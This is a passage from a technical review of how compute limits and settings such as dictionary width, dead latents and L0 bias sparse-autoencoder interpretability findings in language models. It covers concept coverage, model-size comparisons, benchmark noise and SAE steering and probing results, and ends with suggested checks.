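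|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 3 million tokens |
| 34M | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in 8 million tokens probably has a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the other two. A concept that occurs once in 20 million tokens is probably missing from all three, though the largest would probably have included it if all 34 million of its latents had been live. Dead latents therefore made the dictionary miss concepts it had room for, and more memory would not have fixed that. If only 7% of the latents had died, as in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, over 31 million would have been live.

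Hardware is a real obstacle for much rarer concepts. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the weights, gradients and running averages of such a dictionary would fill the memory of more than 900 GPUs with 80 GB each. Templeton and colleagues also point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation would then grow with the square of that number, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

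This bias makes rare concepts look absent, so it mainly affects claims that a model lacks a concept and surveys of what a model represents. It doesn't cast doubt on latents that researchers did find. The Claude study avoids the error because it compared three dictionary widths and reported that even the widest was incomplete. The risk is greater for researchers who search a single narrow dictionary. If the same rule held for Gemma 2, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would probably miss a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while one with a million latents would probably include it.

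A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for New York City would have to know which latents to combine.

The rule is also approximate. It comes from single-word concepts at one layer of one model, and the word counts include other meanings. For example, the count for the element lead includes the verb "lead". The SAEs' training text was very similar to the model's own, so the group couldn't tell which text determined whether a concept got a latent. If the SAE's text matters most, a developer could find a rare concept by training the SAE on text that mentions it often, without a larger dictionary.

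### Comparing models of different sizes

A fixed dictionary size can make a larger model look harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach a given error, and that their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

Suppose that with 16,384 latents the unexplained variance is 30% for a small model and 40% for a large one, and that each doubling of the dictionary removes 15% of the remaining error for the small model and 10% for the large one. The large model would then need six to seven times as many latents to reach 30%. Widening both dictionaries equally would not remove the bias. After three doublings, the unexplained variance would be 18% for the small model and 29% for the large one, so the large model would look even worse by comparison.

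The comparison at equal width correctly shows that someone who can train only 16,384 latents will explain less of the large model. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the large model organizes its concepts less clearly, because it may just have more of them. A fixed expansion factor gives the large model more latents, but not necessarily enough, so comparing the models at several widths is safer.

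Larger models can also look harder to interpret for reasons unrelated to dictionary size. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well individual latents detect concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Latents chosen by their published descriptions averaged 0.745 on the smaller model and 0.645 on the larger one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a linear classifier trained directly on the activations scored 0.94 on both, so the concepts were no harder to find in the larger model. Latents chosen with labeled examples scored 0.92 on both, so the larger model's dictionaries did contain suitable latents, but the descriptions often identified the wrong ones.

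### Many studies, few dictionaries

Wu and colleagues used ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope to reduce training costs. They stopped at the 9B model because no list of concepts was public for the 27B dictionaries. Michaud, Tian, Zaher and their colleagues also used Gemma Scope SAEs in their studies of feature manifolds, latent sensitivity and activation curvature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used them for most of their experiments.

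Papers that share a set of SAEs are not fully independent evidence. If the SAEs have a fault, for example because their L0 is too low, every study that uses them inherits it. The studies' results may then agree without showing anything about SAEs trained differently.

The availability of latent descriptions further limits which settings researchers study. Kantamneni and colleagues ran one set of tests on a dictionary with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114 because Neuronpedia had descriptions for it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) say in *Steering LLMs?* that Wu and colleagues based their conclusions on SAEs with a high L0 for the same reason. Describing millions of latents takes many calls to a language model, so cost can influence the choice of settings even when someone else has paid for the training.

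Findings about a single latent carry an additional risk. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs that behave similarly can have mostly different latents, so a latent that several papers discuss may be missing from another SAE with the same settings.

Reuse also has advantages, because it makes results comparable and makes faults in a popular dictionary more likely to be found. Gemma Scope includes several values of L0 at every site and several widths at some layers, so researchers can often test other settings without training anything. Kantamneni and colleagues did this and also repeated their core results with Llama Scope.

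### Inexpensive tests

Limited computation can also affect how researchers evaluate their dictionaries. Gao and colleagues considered it extremely expensive to have GPT-4 test whether descriptions of latents were too broad. They used short token patterns instead, although they expected overly broad descriptions to become more of a problem as dictionaries grew and latents became more specific.

The choice of substitute affects which settings look best. Token patterns favored a low L0, while the group's probes, which also take little compute, favored a higher one. Two developers who choose different tests of this kind could therefore settle on different values of L0, each with evidence that their choice is better.

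Some standard tests are also too noisy to compare settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six SAEBench tests five times each on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. The table shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is probably more than noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
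| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The two concept-removal tests (spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation) had a worse problem. With 500 latents deleted, scores fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test. This weakens the case against wide dictionaries, because SAEBench's evidence that they do worse at removing concepts comes from these two tests. Chanin didn't audit the absorption and sensitivity measures, so the evidence from those is unaffected.

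Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting, with three random starts for each. On several tests, a different setting scored best with each random start. The rankings from different tests were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed much more from one another. A group that trains each variant once and runs one test could easily adopt a setting that scored best by chance.

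This kind of noise doesn't consistently favor wide or narrow dictionaries, but it can hide a real effect of width or L0. More reliable tests don't necessarily require much more hardware. The most reliable one in the audit is a simple probing test that differs from the standard version mainly in using 113 datasets instead of five and tuning its classifiers more carefully.

### Do poor settings explain the negative results?

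In 2025, two studies found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at practical tasks. If a low budget had led the researchers to use poor SAE settings, these results would reflect the hardware more than the method.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. Some classifiers used SAE latents and others used Gemma 2 9B's activations directly. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first with SAE methods among the candidates and then without them. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE method for 14 tasks, but including SAE methods slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no overall gain when there were few examples, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong.

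The researchers tested how width and L0 affected SAE classifiers. Width made little difference, but a higher L0 helped, so a low L0 may have hurt earlier SAE classifiers. The researchers therefore used the highest available L0 at widths of 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, but SAEs still gave no overall advantage. In a separate comparison of eight SAE designs, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

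Some of the failures also look unlikely to disappear with more hardware. One latent in the 131,000-latent dictionary scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A wider dictionary might split the concept by language even further. The million-latent dictionary had a latent for ungrammatical sentences that exposed wrong labels in a standard dataset, but ordinary logistic regression exposed them too.

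Weak baselines can cause the opposite error by making SAEs look better than they are. When SAE classifiers used every token of a prompt and the baselines used only the last one, SAEs won on 19.6% of 60 tasks. That fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token.

Even a million latents may be far too few for an SAE. *SynthSAEBench* gave each SAE only a quarter as many latents as there were features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider SAEs for language models to be always too narrow. If a model had a billion features, a million latents could cover only 0.1% of them, and flat scores between 16,000 and a million latents would not rule out gains at much greater widths. But the probing tasks mostly involve fairly common concepts, which should be among the first to get latents. The competing classifiers also have an advantage at any dictionary size, because they train on labeled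 examples of the concept being tested.

To evaluate steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model's text a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, as Wang and colleagues did. In the table, LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and "difference of averages" uses the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
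|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | — |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The researchers took their concepts from published descriptions of the dictionaries' own latents, so missing latents can't explain the low steering scores. They partly blame the descriptions, which tend to concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Using labeled examples to choose latents fixed most of the problem in detection but did not improve steering.

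In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 helps explain the poor steering. If a latent mixes several features, strengthening it activates all of them, which can produce combinations that are new to the model, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. They did not test this explanation.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results are evidence against it. They compared where latents fire with the tags users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They then tuned the steering strength for each latent. Their dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B had 131,000 latents and an L0 of only about 10, lower than in the SAEs behind the original result. Steering still came close to the LoRA score on several forums, but stayed below prompting. Dictionaries with a higher L0 did about as well.

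This test was easier because it used the best-matching latents and simple topics such as baseball, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler topics. But the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions, so the choice of latent itself matters. A low L0 may still have degraded many of the latents that weren't selected.

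Jørgensen and Hansen's method doesn't need unusual hardware. They developed it on a consumer graphics card, and the whole experiment took less than 24 hours on one H100 machine for most forums. The low steering scores in the original study therefore seem to result more from how researchers chose and described latents than from settings required by hardware limits.

### Checks that a study could report

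Researchers can test for most of these biases directly. The right check depends on the kind of finding.

| Finding | Check |
|---|---|
| A latent represents a concept | Look for a matching latent at half and double the width and L0, and after a different random start |
| A model has no latent for a concept | Report the number of live latents and the concept's frequency, and train a classifier on the activations |
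| One model is harder to interpret than another | Compare them at several widths |
| One setting is better than another | Train each version several times and compare the difference with the test's noise |
| SAEs do worse than another method | Repeat the test at the lowest and highest available L0, with latents chosen from labeled examples |

The classifier in the second row tests whether a latent is missing because the model lacks the information or because the dictionary failed to capture it. If the classifier detects the concept in the activations, the dictionary is at fault.

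Training at half and double the original width, and then at half and double the original L0, takes five runs including the original. If training time is proportional to width, five runs centered on a width of 16,000 would take about three hours on two GPUs at the speed of Wang and colleagues' training on Gemma 2 2B. For models of proteins or molecules, which often lack labeled tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average similarity between latents to check whether L0 is much too low.

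A group without enough memory to double the dictionary width can still check whether its finding changes at half the width. If it does, it may well change again at double. A finding that stays the same is weaker evidence that width doesn't matter, because doubling the width only halves how often a concept must occur to be likely to have a latent. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would be missing from all five dictionaries.
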